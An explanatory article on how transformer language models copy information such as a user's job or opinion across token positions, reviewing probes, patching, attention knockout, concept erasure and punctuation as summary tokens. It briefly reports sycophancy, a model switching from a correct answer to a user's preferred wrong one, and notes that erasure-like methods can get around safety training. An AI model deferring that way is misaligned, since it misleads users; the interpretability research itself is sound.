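# Redundant copies of information across token positions in transformers

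## Background: layers, positions and attention

The transformer is the neural network design used in almost all current language models, including those in ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector (a long list of numbers) for each token at each stage of the computation. When the text mentions something early on, such as the user's job, the network can copy that information into the vectors of one or more later tokens. If more than one vector could supply the information by itself, the copies are redundant. An engineer who edits only one of these vectors to make the model disregard the user's job may then see no effect.

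Suppose a user writes "I am a nurse. I believe the answer is (B)." and then gives a multiple-choice question that the model must answer with a letter. Somebody might want to track two attributes in this prompt, the user's job and the user's opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used the opinion sentence to study cases where a model abandons an answer it would otherwise get right because the user prefers a wrong one.

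### The grid of states

A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, would split the two sentences into about thirteen tokens: "I", "am", "a", "nurse", a full stop, and so on, ending with "(", "B" and ")." (many tokenisers treat the closing bracket and full stop as one token). A token's *position* is its place in the sequence, so "nurse" is at position 4 and "B" is at position 12.

The model gives each token a starting vector and then updates that vector in a stack of layers. The vector at one position after one layer is a *state*, which researchers also call the hidden state or the residual stream. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) lays these states out as a grid. When the diagram is turned so that positions run across the page and layers run up it, each column shows the states at one token, and each row shows the states of the whole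 text after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the three models that Chen and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, so a text of thirteen tokens has 416 states.

A layer adds to a state and does not overwrite it. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside each layer). The MLP takes its input from position $i$ alone. At position 4 it can turn "nurse" into things that go with nursing, hospitals for instance, but it cannot put any of that at position 5. Attention is the only part of the layer that can. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, built their experiments on exactly this point: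 if information from one token matters at another, attention must have carried it there.

Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. To update the state at a position, a head gives a weight to every position it can read, takes a weighted sum of the information there and adds the result to the current state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as a unit that reads from the states of other positions and writes to the current one. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that a model without attention heads can predict the next token only from the current one. It could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but at the end of the nurse's prompt it would have no access to the job, the opinion or the question.

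Elhage and colleagues also explain why they prefer the name "residual stream" to the older "embedding", which suggests a vector that represents its own token. They believe that part of the vector at a position often holds information about other tokens, so the vector at a full stop may represent more than the full stop. Information that a layer adds stays in the vector unless a later layer deletes it. Their detailed analysis covered only toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, so it doesn't show how much information about other tokens each position holds in a large model.

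### Which way information can travel

Models in the GPT family use a *causal mask*, which lets each position read from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones. The model applies the mask by adding a number to each attention score before it turns the scores into weights. That number is zero for permitted pairs of positions and minus infinity for the rest, which makes their weight zero.

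So the positions before "nurse" cannot contain the fact that this user is a nurse, and every copy must lie to the right of its source. It must also lie higher in the grid, because a head in one layer reads the states that the layer below produced. The first thirteen columns are the same whatever question follows them. If attention copies "nurse" onto the full stop at position 5, the question cannot affect what that copy contains.

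BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words, has no causal mask. Its heads attend in both directions, so even the "I" at position 1 could hold a copy of "nurse". Results from BERT therefore need some care when applied to GPT-style models, where a token's information can move only to later positions.

The mask also reduces the computation needed to generate text. A language model produces its reply one token at a time, and because new tokens never change the states of earlier ones, the model doesn't need to recompute those states. A head reads two vectors from each position, both computed from the state there: a key, which helps to set the weight, and a value, which is the content the head retrieves. The *key-value cache* stores these pairs for every earlier position at every layer, and the heads read from it when the model processes each new token.

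The cache adds no information, but it matters when someone edits states. Once the keys and values for position 5 are cached, changing the newest state does not change them. Even changing the state at position 5 has no effect on later tokens unless someone also recomputes the cached keys and values.

### Copies and look-ups

The *source position* of an attribute is a position whose own token states it, here 4 for the job and 12 for the opinion. A *copy* is information about the attribute in the state of any other position, in any format. A previous-token head makes the simplest kind of copy by writing information about each token into the position after it (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Such a head would copy "nurse" into the full stop at position 5. A copy need not preserve the word, so a state that holds only "works in health care" would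 also count. Later heads can recover information many layers after an earlier head wrote it (*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025).

A *readable copy* is one from which a probe, a small classifier trained on states, can predict the attribute. A *used copy* is one whose removal or replacement changes the model's output, alone or jointly with other copies. These come apart quite easily. A state may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation touches, as Barez and colleagues point out, and a probe will happily read those. (The opposite can happen too, if the format suits the model's own heads but defeats the probe.)

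*Redundant copies* are copies that can each supply the attribute without the others. Suppose the opinion "B" is stored both at the closing bracket in position 13 and at a later token of the question. The model still answers (B) if we replace either copy alone, but if we replace both, it answers (D), the letter it would have chosen without the opinion. Each copy looks unused when tested alone, so the definition of a used copy includes the words "alone or jointly".

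In a *look-up*, by contrast, the position being computed attends directly to the source, with no copy in between. For example, a head at the end of the prompt may read the "B" from position 12. This puts a copy of the information in the final position's state, but it still counts as a look-up because the model needed no intermediate copy.

An idealised version of the example shows how the cases differ in an experiment. Suppose the opinion reaches the final position by one route only, and a researcher tries three separate tests:

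| How the opinion reaches the final position | Probe the states at position 13 | Replace the states at position 13 | Block the final position from reading position 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up, no copy at 13 | fails | same answer | answer changes |
| Look-up, with an unused copy at 13 | succeeds | same answer | answer changes |
| One used copy, at 13 | succeeds | answer changes | same answer |
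| Redundant copies, at 13 and later | succeeds | same answer | same answer |

Real models can mix these routes, which makes the results much harder to interpret. In the last row, neither intervention changes the answer, so a researcher who tried only those two might conclude that the model doesn't use the user's opinion, when it actually has two copies of it.

### Why remove an attribute

Fairness is the oldest motive for removing information from a model. According to *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a widely used removal method, popular notions of fairness require that a protected attribute, such as gender or race, have no causal effect on a prediction. If the attribute never enters the model's computation, it can't affect the result. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) makes the same case for removal but warns that people can use closely related methods to get around a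 language model's safety training.

Deference to the user is a newer concern. A model that switches from a right answer to a wrong one because the user said "(B)" is a poor source of information. Chen and colleagues want interventions that stop the user's opinion from influencing the answer without reducing factual accuracy.

The remaining motive is scientific. A researcher can test whether a model relies on the user's job by removing the job from its states and checking whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may have used the information even if the output stays the same, since redundant representations or other pathways may preserve the behaviour.

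### Four tools

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from states. To test whether position 5 holds the user's job, a researcher collects the states at that position from many prompts with different jobs, trains the probe on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. Most researchers prefer linear probes, because a very flexible classifier may succeed through its own capacity to find patterns. Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with a probe trained on randomly assigned labels, for much the same reason. High accuracy shows that a copy of the attribute can be read from that position, but not whether the model uses it.

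*Patching* means replacing a state, or the output of a head, in one run of the model with the corresponding one from another run. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all the states. They then ran each prompt again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject ("The Space Needle"), so that the model tended to stop giving the right answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single state from the clean run. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state at the last token of the subject after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Unlike a probe's result, this is evidence that the state helps to produce the answer.

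One can also patch in the harmful direction. In the nurse's prompt, this could mean taking the state at position 13 from a run with "(C)" and inserting it into the run with "(B)".

*Attention cutting* blocks chosen positions from reading chosen earlier positions at chosen layers, without editing the states directly. It shows at which layers information has to move between positions, while patching can show that a state matters. Geva and colleagues, who call the method attention knockout, set extra entries of the causal mask to minus infinity. They stopped the last position from reading the subject of a factual query across a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter model). In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the model's original answer by up to 60%. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) applied a slightly modified version to prompts in English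 and other languages, and found the large drops between layers 10 and 20 for both English and non-English prompts.

*Erasure* edits states so that a given class of probes can no longer predict the attribute, ideally with little damage to everything else. For linear probes, linear guardedness is an exact standard. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) defines it as the condition that no linear predictor using the edited vector has lower prediction error than the best constant guess. The method in *LEACE* meets that standard with the smallest average squared change to the vectors that a linear edit plus a constant shift can achieve.

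Under this definition, a concept erased for a given class of probes may still be recoverable by other probes. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a toy case with two groups of two points in a plane. After LEACE, a linear probe cannot tell the groups apart, but a non-linear boundary still separates them. Whether a language model's later layers can use information that a linear probe cannot is an empirical question. *LEACE* assumes that they mostly can't, because networks seem to encode many features linearly, and proposes *concept scrubbing*, which fits and applies the erasure at every layer in turn.

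## How attention writes an attribute onto later positions

Attention's contribution to a state is a sum over heads, and each head contributes a weighted sum of the states it can read. With this written out in full, the state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{k}\sum_{j\le i} \alpha_{ij}^{k}\, W_{OV}^{k}\, h_j^{(\ell-1)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

The old state and the MLP's output $m$ appear as before. In the double sum, $k$ indexes the heads and $j$ indexes the positions that position $i$ can attend to. The weight that head $k$ gives to position $j$ is $\alpha_{ij}^{k}$, and $W_{OV}^{k}$ is the head's *value-output matrix*. *RoVE* (2026), which proposes a variant of attention, describes this matrix as a map from the vector at position $j$ to the update at position $i$.

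Real models are more complicated than the equation. For example, they normalise the scale of a state before a head or MLP reads it, and many use more elaborate MLPs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists these complications but keeps the additive form as a useful simplification.

### One copying step

Suppose the nurse's prompt continues with a question that ends at position 30, and an attention head copies the opinion, "B", there from position 12. The head has to select position 12 as the source and then transfer information from it.

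To select the source, the head computes a query from the state at position 30 and a key from the state at every position up to 30. The score for a pair of positions is the dot product of query and key, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q h_i)^\top (W_K h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{j'\le i}\exp(s_{ij'})}$$

The attention weights at each position add up to one, so the source shares that total with everything else in the prompt. The letter "B" alone would make a poor key here, because the question may well contain another "B". For the head to pick out position 12, earlier layers probably had to mark that position as the user's answer, which already requires some copying from the words before it.

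Elhage and colleagues analyzed an example of this in a two-layer model. An *induction head* attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. It can locate that token only because a previous-token head in the layer below has copied information about each token to the next position, where the induction head uses it as a key.

The value-output matrix then determines what the head transfers. It is the product of two smaller matrices, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. $W_V$ extracts part of the source state, and $W_O$ sets the direction in which the head adds the result to the state at position 30. If the opinion lies along a direction $u$ at the source, the copy lies along $W_{OV}u$, which can be quite different from $u$. A probe trained at position 12 may then fail at position 30 even though the opinion is there. Different heads can also write in different directions,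 so a copy on a noun may be encoded differently from a copy on a verb.

A head usually transfers only a small part of a state, because the vector between $W_V$ and $W_O$ often has 64 or 128 dimensions, while a large model's states can have thousands. Elhage and colleagues mention heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words without copying the words themselves. This helps a model choose pronouns and verb forms.

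The equation also shows how redundant copies can arise. A head adds $\alpha_{ij}W_{OV}h_j$ from position $j$ to position $i$, and the destination $i$ affects this vector only through the weight $\alpha_{ij}$. If ten later positions give the source the same weight, the head adds the same vector to all ten. One head will therefore produce redundant copies whenever several positions have similar queries, without a separate mechanism for duplication.

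Where a head reads and what it transfers are separate in principle, but they may be linked in trained models. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained simplified stand-ins for the attention layers of an 18-layer model, and their results suggest that models learn the two together. They also found that heads share the work of moving information. When they allowed only one head to carry each piece of information, the stand-in usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They ask readers to treat these results as preliminary. If the results hold up, several heads will often produce a single copy together, sometimes across more than one layer.

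A later head can use the copy at position 30 as part of a value, key or query. In a value, the copy is content that the head moves to another position. In a key, it helps other positions attend to position 30, and in a query it affects which positions position 30 attends to. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes a mechanism in which the model places the same information at two tokens. The match between these copies later allows the second token to attend to the first and retrieve what else is stored there.

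When a head passes on information that an earlier head copied, the attention weights of the two heads multiply, as do their value-output matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head. They found that virtual heads contributed little in their two-layer model, but speculated that larger models use them more.

### A numerical example

An invented example shows how strong a copy must be for a probe to read it. The source state represents the opinion as +1 for "(B)" and −1 for "(C)". This number is multiplied by 0.8 by the head's value-output matrix, and then by the attention weight. Everything else in the destination state acts as normally distributed noise along the same direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

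With an attention weight of 0.3, the copy is $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ in size, positive or negative. A probe that checks the sign is right with probability $\Phi(0.24/0.1) = \Phi(2.4)$, or about 99%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a weight of 0.05, the copy shrinks to 0.04 and the accuracy falls to about 66%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Suppose twenty positions each hold one of these weak copies, and the probe averages them. The signal remains 0.04, but the noise falls by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$.

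| What the probe reads | Attention weight | Signal | Noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong copy | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 99% |
| One weak copy | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 66% |
| Average of twenty weak copies | 0.05 each | 0.04 | 0.022 | 96% |

The model can do the same averaging without a probe. A head that attends evenly to the twenty positions gives each a weight of 1/20, so the sum it computes is this average. Twenty copies that look negligible individually could therefore supply the opinion almost as reliably as the strong copy.

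All this assumes that the noise is independent across positions, which is optimistic. Neighbouring states share most of their context, and a head that gives the source a weight of 0.05 puts the other 0.95 on other tokens, often the same ones from each position. If the noise is identical everywhere, averaging the copies is no better than using one. If the noise at any two positions has a correlation of 0.5, averaging twenty copies gives only about 71%, and adding more barely helps.

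Copies of copies also violate the assumption. Suppose a second head with the same scaling reads the strong copy with a weight of 0.5. It writes a signal of $0.24 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.096$ plus 0.4 times the strong copy's noise. If the new position adds its own noise of 0.1, a probe there would be right about 81% of the time, but its mistakes would tend to coincide with those of a probe on the strong copy.

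### A copying step in a large model

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, traced a copying step in Google's Gemma-3-27B. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a newline, and let it write the second. The model has to take the rhyme from "fright". The newline, one of the tokens where copies seem to collect, could hold a copy of that rhyme.

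They patched in single states from a prompt with a different rhyme and counted how often the model's second line switched to that rhyme. Replacing the state at "fright" worked very well in the early layers, but the effect fell sharply around layer 30. Replacing the state at the newline began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it switched the rhyme in 63% of completions. By then the model had evidently moved the rhyme information to the newline, so changing the state at "fright" had little effect.

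To find the heads responsible, Ma and Rui ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how much attention the newline gave to the rhyming word. Three heads gave it weights of 0.95 to 0.99, far above anything in the invented example. But replacing any one head's output at the newline had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, switched 46% of completions. This fits Jermyn and colleagues' finding that a function can be spread across several heads, and it means that a researcher who tested the heads one at a time would have missed this route.

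A stricter test isolated the path from the rhyming word through the five heads to the newline. Ma and Rui changed only the state at the word and recorded the heads' resulting outputs at the newline. When they inserted those outputs into a run on the original prompt, 57% of completions switched, about 90% of the rate they got by replacing the newline's entire state (63%). The estimates come from five pairs of prompts with twenty completions each, so the confidence intervals are wide (48% to 78% for the 63% figure), but the change of position around layer 30 appeared consistently across the pairs.

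The same experiment also suggests that models don't always use what they copy. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes could read the upcoming rhyme at the newline, yet replacing the newline's state had almost no effect at any layer, while replacing the state at the rhyming word worked throughout. If the newline had held a working backup, the old rhyme should have survived when Ma and Rui changed the word's state at a late layer, but it mostly didn't. These two models seem to retrieve the rhyme from the rhyming word when they need it, without using the copy at the newline.

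### Why training produces copies

In next-token prediction, the loss at each position measures only how well the model predicted the following token, so it isn't obvious why training would put a user's opinion in the state at some intervening word. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*

One possible reason a model copies an attribute to a later position is that it helps with the prediction at that position. After "I am a nurse. I work in a", knowing the job helps the model predict "hospital", so training rewards an attention head that copies the job to the position of the final "a". Later positions can then read the job from there, even if training never rewarded storing it for later use. Wu and colleagues call this the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis.

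The other explanation, *pre-caching*, is that the model stores information that is useless for the next token because it will help with later ones. Training can reward this because later positions read earlier states. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$, the full training gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

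The terms with $j > i$ adjust the computation at one position to reduce the loss at a later one. Wu and colleagues trained *myopic* models without those terms. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but its training never shapes what those positions store to help later ones. How much worse it performs than an ordinary model measures how much pre-caching matters.

The first experiment used a task that rewards storage. The model receives a random number $x_n$ at each step. Usually it must output that number, but with probability $p$ it must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. The easy method is to compute each sine when its number arrives and add them up later. Two-layer transformers learned this method, and probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ in the state at position $n$ after the first layer. The models stored each sine even with $p$ at 0.01, when the chance of never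 needing it is about 90%. Their error was 0.096, against 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

In that task, each position stores a calculation on its own input rather than a copy from another position. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) uses a task that requires copying. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. To solve it, a two-layer model must record at each position whether the previous token was "A". This record copies information from the previous position, and it cannot help predict the next token during the random half. Ordinary models learned the task, but myopic ones could not.

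Rofin and colleagues also identified *circuit sharing*, a source of copies that Wu and colleagues had not analysed. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a head that learns to fetch the user's opinion where the model uses it may also fetch it at other positions with similar queries, whether or not it is useful there or later. To test this, they trained models with one set of weights for the first half of the sequence and another for the second. Probes for the useless information performed worst when they removed both pre-caching and sharing, and restoring either one improved the probes' performance.

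Circuit sharing may be the best explanation for copies that a probe can read but the model never uses. Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer on Othello moves and examined board squares that did not affect which moves were legal next. The model still represented those squares, though less well than the squares that did. On their measure of each training signal's contribution, the 95% interval was 2.9 to 9.9 for circuit sharing and 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching. The contribution from next-token prediction was indistinguishable from zero.

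On ordinary text the case for pre-caching is weaker. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier tokens, so breadcrumbs alone can provide most of that benefit. It fell further behind the ordinary model as the preceding text grew longer, which suggests that 64-token sequences understate the value of storage in long prompts. In further training of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic versions grew with model size.

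Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap, 2.53 against 3.29, in tiny models trained on children's stories, also with 64 tokens at a time. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-caching matters mainly in big models. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the two groups defined myopic training differently. In Wu and colleagues' version, a head could still learn how to read earlier states. Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradient after the model had computed the keys and values, so the weights that produce them got no training signal from later positions reading earlier ones. Their myopic models may therefore have been worse at reading earlier states as well as at storing information for later positions.

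Even where models pre-cache, the stored information may not amount to a plan for the coming words. In Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues found that features with a relatively large effect on later predictions were less useful than other features for linearly decoding upcoming tokens, which they take as support for the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that planning increases with size. Some models represent a word such as "accountant" in advance and therefore write "an" rather than "a" before it, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets. How far ahead models prepare also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on artificial grammars prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models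 trained to find paths also stored a good deal about more distant ones.

These experiments show that training can produce copies for at least three reasons, and that a copy doesn't have to be useful to the model. None of them tracked a user's job or opinion through a prompt.

### What happens to a copy afterwards

A copy stays in a state unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues suspected that models do this to free up space, because the neurons and heads that write to a state far outnumber its dimensions. They had seen hints of this in neurons and heads whose outputs pointed roughly opposite to their inputs.

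Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with 512-dimensional states. They took the output $b$ of one head in layer 0 (the model's first layer, since they count from zero) and measured how much of it remained in the state $a$ at later points:

$$\text{projection ratio} = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

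A ratio of one means that the output is fully present, and a ratio of zero means that nothing remains along its direction. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio stayed close to one until the end of layer 1 and dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of about 91% of the earlier head's output. Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the six heads' input to check that the heads were responding to it. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the removal depended on the heads reading the earlier head's output.

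This measurement covers only one head's output in the residual stream of one small model, so it doesn't show that the model lost an attribute. When Janiak and colleagues fed the layer-0 head unrelated text, its apparent contribution to the predictions they examined hardly changed, so the part of its output they measured in that test may have held little information about the prompt. Heads in layer 1 could also have copied information from the output to other positions before layer 2 removed it.

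In another example, a small model kept information it no longer needed. The example builds on *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), in which Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from random processes with hidden states. The next token depends on the hidden state, which the model never sees directly. They found that the trained models linearly represented the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states.

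An informal follow-up added a "coin toss" to a toy version of this task. The result affected the sequence for a while and then stopped mattering. It remained readable in the residual stream long afterwards, although an efficient predictor could have discarded it and the experimenter expected the transformer to do so. The model apparently didn't use these late copies, since removing the direction that encoded the result no longer changed its predictions. Removing that direction while the toss still mattered made the loss jump.

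Narrowing the model's states did not by itself make it lose the coin's result, probably because the tokens revealing the result were still in the context and attention could recompute it at every new position. The result may therefore have persisted through repeated look-ups more than as a single stored record. The narrower models did begin to lose information when the task included many coins that no longer mattered, and they lost the oldest results first.

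## Punctuation and other tokens where copies collect

Real models spread copies less evenly than the invented example above, which gave twenty positions equally weak copies of an opinion. Commas, full stops and newlines have little meaning themselves, but their states often hold more information about the preceding text than the states of nearby words do. A *summary token* is a token whose state gathers information about the text before it, so that later positions can read that information there instead of from the original words.

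BERT is designed with a special classification token in every input, whose state can represent the whole text. GPT-style models have no comparable token built in, so if a comma plays this role, the model must have learned to use it that way in training.

Copies may plausibly collect at punctuation for several reasons, although the experiments below don't test them directly. A comma has little meaning of its own, so its state has room for other information. In "John hates parties,", the comma is the first token to show that the phrase is complete. Later heads can find it easily, because a query that matches punctuation picks out only a few positions per sentence. The breadcrumbs hypothesis adds that almost any word can follow a full stop, so a good prediction there depends on the general meaning of the text.

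### Which states reveal the most context

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text they could reconstruct from the states at a single position. They took the states at that position from every layer, combined them into one vector $e_i$ with a small trained network, and gave the vector to a trainable copy of the original model. The copy then tried to reproduce all the text before that position. The score is the reconstruction loss:

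$$C_i = -\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the preceding tokens, and a low score means the vector contains a lot of information about them. On fragments of Wikipedia articles, determiners (words like "the") and punctuation had the lowest average loss, while nouns had among the highest. The ordering held for models of different sizes from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

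These copies are readable only in a very generous sense, because the probe is a trained copy of an entire language model, which makes it extremely flexible. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may depend on how the reconstruction network is designed and trained.

They also tested whether models need these tokens by deleting them from two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k hides a few relevant facts among up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. Without punctuation, the four models lost 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU and 2.9 to 5.1 on BABILong. Removing common function words lowered accuracy more, for example by 6.5 points on MMLU for Llama-3-8B. Removing only the articles made almost no difference to that model on BABILong (38.9% against 38.8%).

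The larger losses on long texts are what we would expect if punctuation stored context. But the test deletes words from the prompt, which makes the English odd and harder to parse, so some loss would be likely even if commas stored nothing. Asking GPT-4o to delete only the tokens that didn't affect the meaning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Testing whether a model uses what is stored at a comma requires leaving the comma in the text and changing the model's hidden state there.

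### Sentiment at commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did this for sentiment (whether a text expresses a positive or negative attitude). They studied GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Five methods for finding a sentiment direction in GPT-2's states gave similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 (1 means identical). One method subtracts the average state at negative adjectives from the average at positive ones.

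Tigges and colleagues' simplest prompts were film reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". In GPT-2 small, some heads at the last position attended directly to "horrible" and "hated". But two heads in layer 7 also wrote the sentiment onto the second "movie", and later heads read it from there. To measure this route, the researchers patched the output of each layer-7 head only where it fed into those later heads. Patching shifted the logit difference, the model's score for positive completions minus its score for negative ones, by 7% for one head and 4% for the other. So a noun can also serve as a summary token, although direct attention to the sentiment words mattered more in this easy task.

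A harder task required the model to track the preferences of two people. A story might begin "Carl hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", then say that Jack has the opposite taste and that both are invited to a gala, and end with "Jack feels very". The logit difference here is between "excited" and "nervous". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do the task.

The heads that mattered most at the final position attended to the repeated name "Jack" or to "feels". The strongest attention from those two positions went to the comma after the phrase about Jack's taste in parties. The preference therefore seems to have travelled from the phrase to the comma, then to the name or "feels", and then to the final position.

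To compare the comma with the phrase, Tigges and colleagues replaced the value vectors at chosen positions with those from a story with the opposite preferences. They froze the attention weights so that only the content at those positions changed. Otherwise, the model could have stopped attending to the commas once their content was replaced.

| Replaced values | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
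| Phrases and commas | −75% |
| Phrases only, commas kept at their original values | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas, one token per person, mattered as much as the phrases. The two separate effects add up to the joint effect, so phrase and comma look more like two contributions to a total than redundant copies. However, freezing the attention probably makes the effects more additive, so a model that can redirect its attention may have more redundancy than the table suggests.

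### A partial bottleneck

Tigges and colleagues call the commas a *partial information bottleneck*, meaning that some of the information about the preference passes through the comma and the rest reaches later positions directly from the phrase. If the bottleneck were complete, all of the information would pass through the comma, and changing the phrase while holding the comma fixed would have no effect.

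Suppose an engineer wants the model to treat Carl as someone who loves parties, and edits the states at "hates" and the words next to it. The comma will pick up the new preference if the edit is made at a layer before the heads at the comma attend to the phrase, but it will still hold the old one if the edit is made later. The middle row of the table simulates the later edit, which had only about half the effect of editing phrases and commas together.

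Such an edit may miss a larger share in longer prompts. In another version of the stories, Tigges and colleagues ended each preference with a full stop ("John loves parties.") and followed it with irrelevant sentences about hats and walks. They then divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases | Full stops' share, if the two effects add up |
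|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

Patching the full stops had less than a third of the effect of patching the phrases when there was no filler, but 15% more effect with 22 tokens of filler. The last column converts the ratio $r$ into a share, $r/(1+r)$, assuming that the effects add up as they did for the commas. If so, a late edit to the phrases alone would miss about a fifth of the joint effect in the shortest stories and more than half in the longest.

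The filler pushes the phrase and its full stop back by the same amount, so it isn't obvious why distance should favour the full stop. Tigges and colleagues found that partly separate groups of heads responded to changes in phrases and in commas, so perhaps the heads that read punctuation attend further back. The ratio could also have risen only because the phrases lost influence. The filler may also have held copies, which the ratio leaves out. Tigges and colleagues describe the result as a first step, and it rests on four lengths of one artificial story.

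Natural text gave a similar picture. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is a collection of one-sentence film reviews, and Tigges and colleagues selected those that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. They then removed the sentiment direction from all states or only from those at commas:

| Edit | Logit difference | Accuracy (100% before the edit) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction removed at every token and layer | −71% | 62% |
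| Random directions removed at every token | less than 1% change | less than 1% change |
| Sentiment direction removed at commas only | −18% | 82% |
| Whole comma states replaced by the average comma state | −17% | 81% |

Tigges and colleagues conclude that commas carried nearly half of what the model achieved through the sentiment direction. That holds for accuracy, where commas account for 18 of the 38 points lost, but on the logit difference they account for 18 of 71, or about a quarter. Both shares are large, given that the commas just happened to be in the reviews and often didn't mark the end of an opinion. Still, most of the effect on both measures came from elsewhere, so removing sentiment information only from the commas would be inadequate, as would removing it only from the sentiment words.

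### Zeroing punctuation in three models

Chauhan and Geiger, in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, reported that GPT-2 small collects information about facts and rules at full stops. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) then asked whether other models depend on punctuation in the same way. They compared GPT-2 small with DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) on the same kind of puzzle, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The answer is true, false or unknown. After fine-tuning, the models got 93% to 96% of the puzzles right.

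In their main intervention, Chauhan and colleagues replaced states with zeros at one layer at a time. To test whether punctuation was *necessary*, they zeroed only the states at the full stops and the question mark, and counted punctuation as necessary at that layer if accuracy collapsed. To test whether it was *sufficient*, they zeroed every state except those at the punctuation. When other positions hold copies of the same information, a position can be sufficient without being necessary.

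The role of punctuation differed greatly across the three models. In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the twelve layers. In DeepSeek, it was sufficient in the first and last layers but necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient but not necessary in layers 12, 15 and 17.

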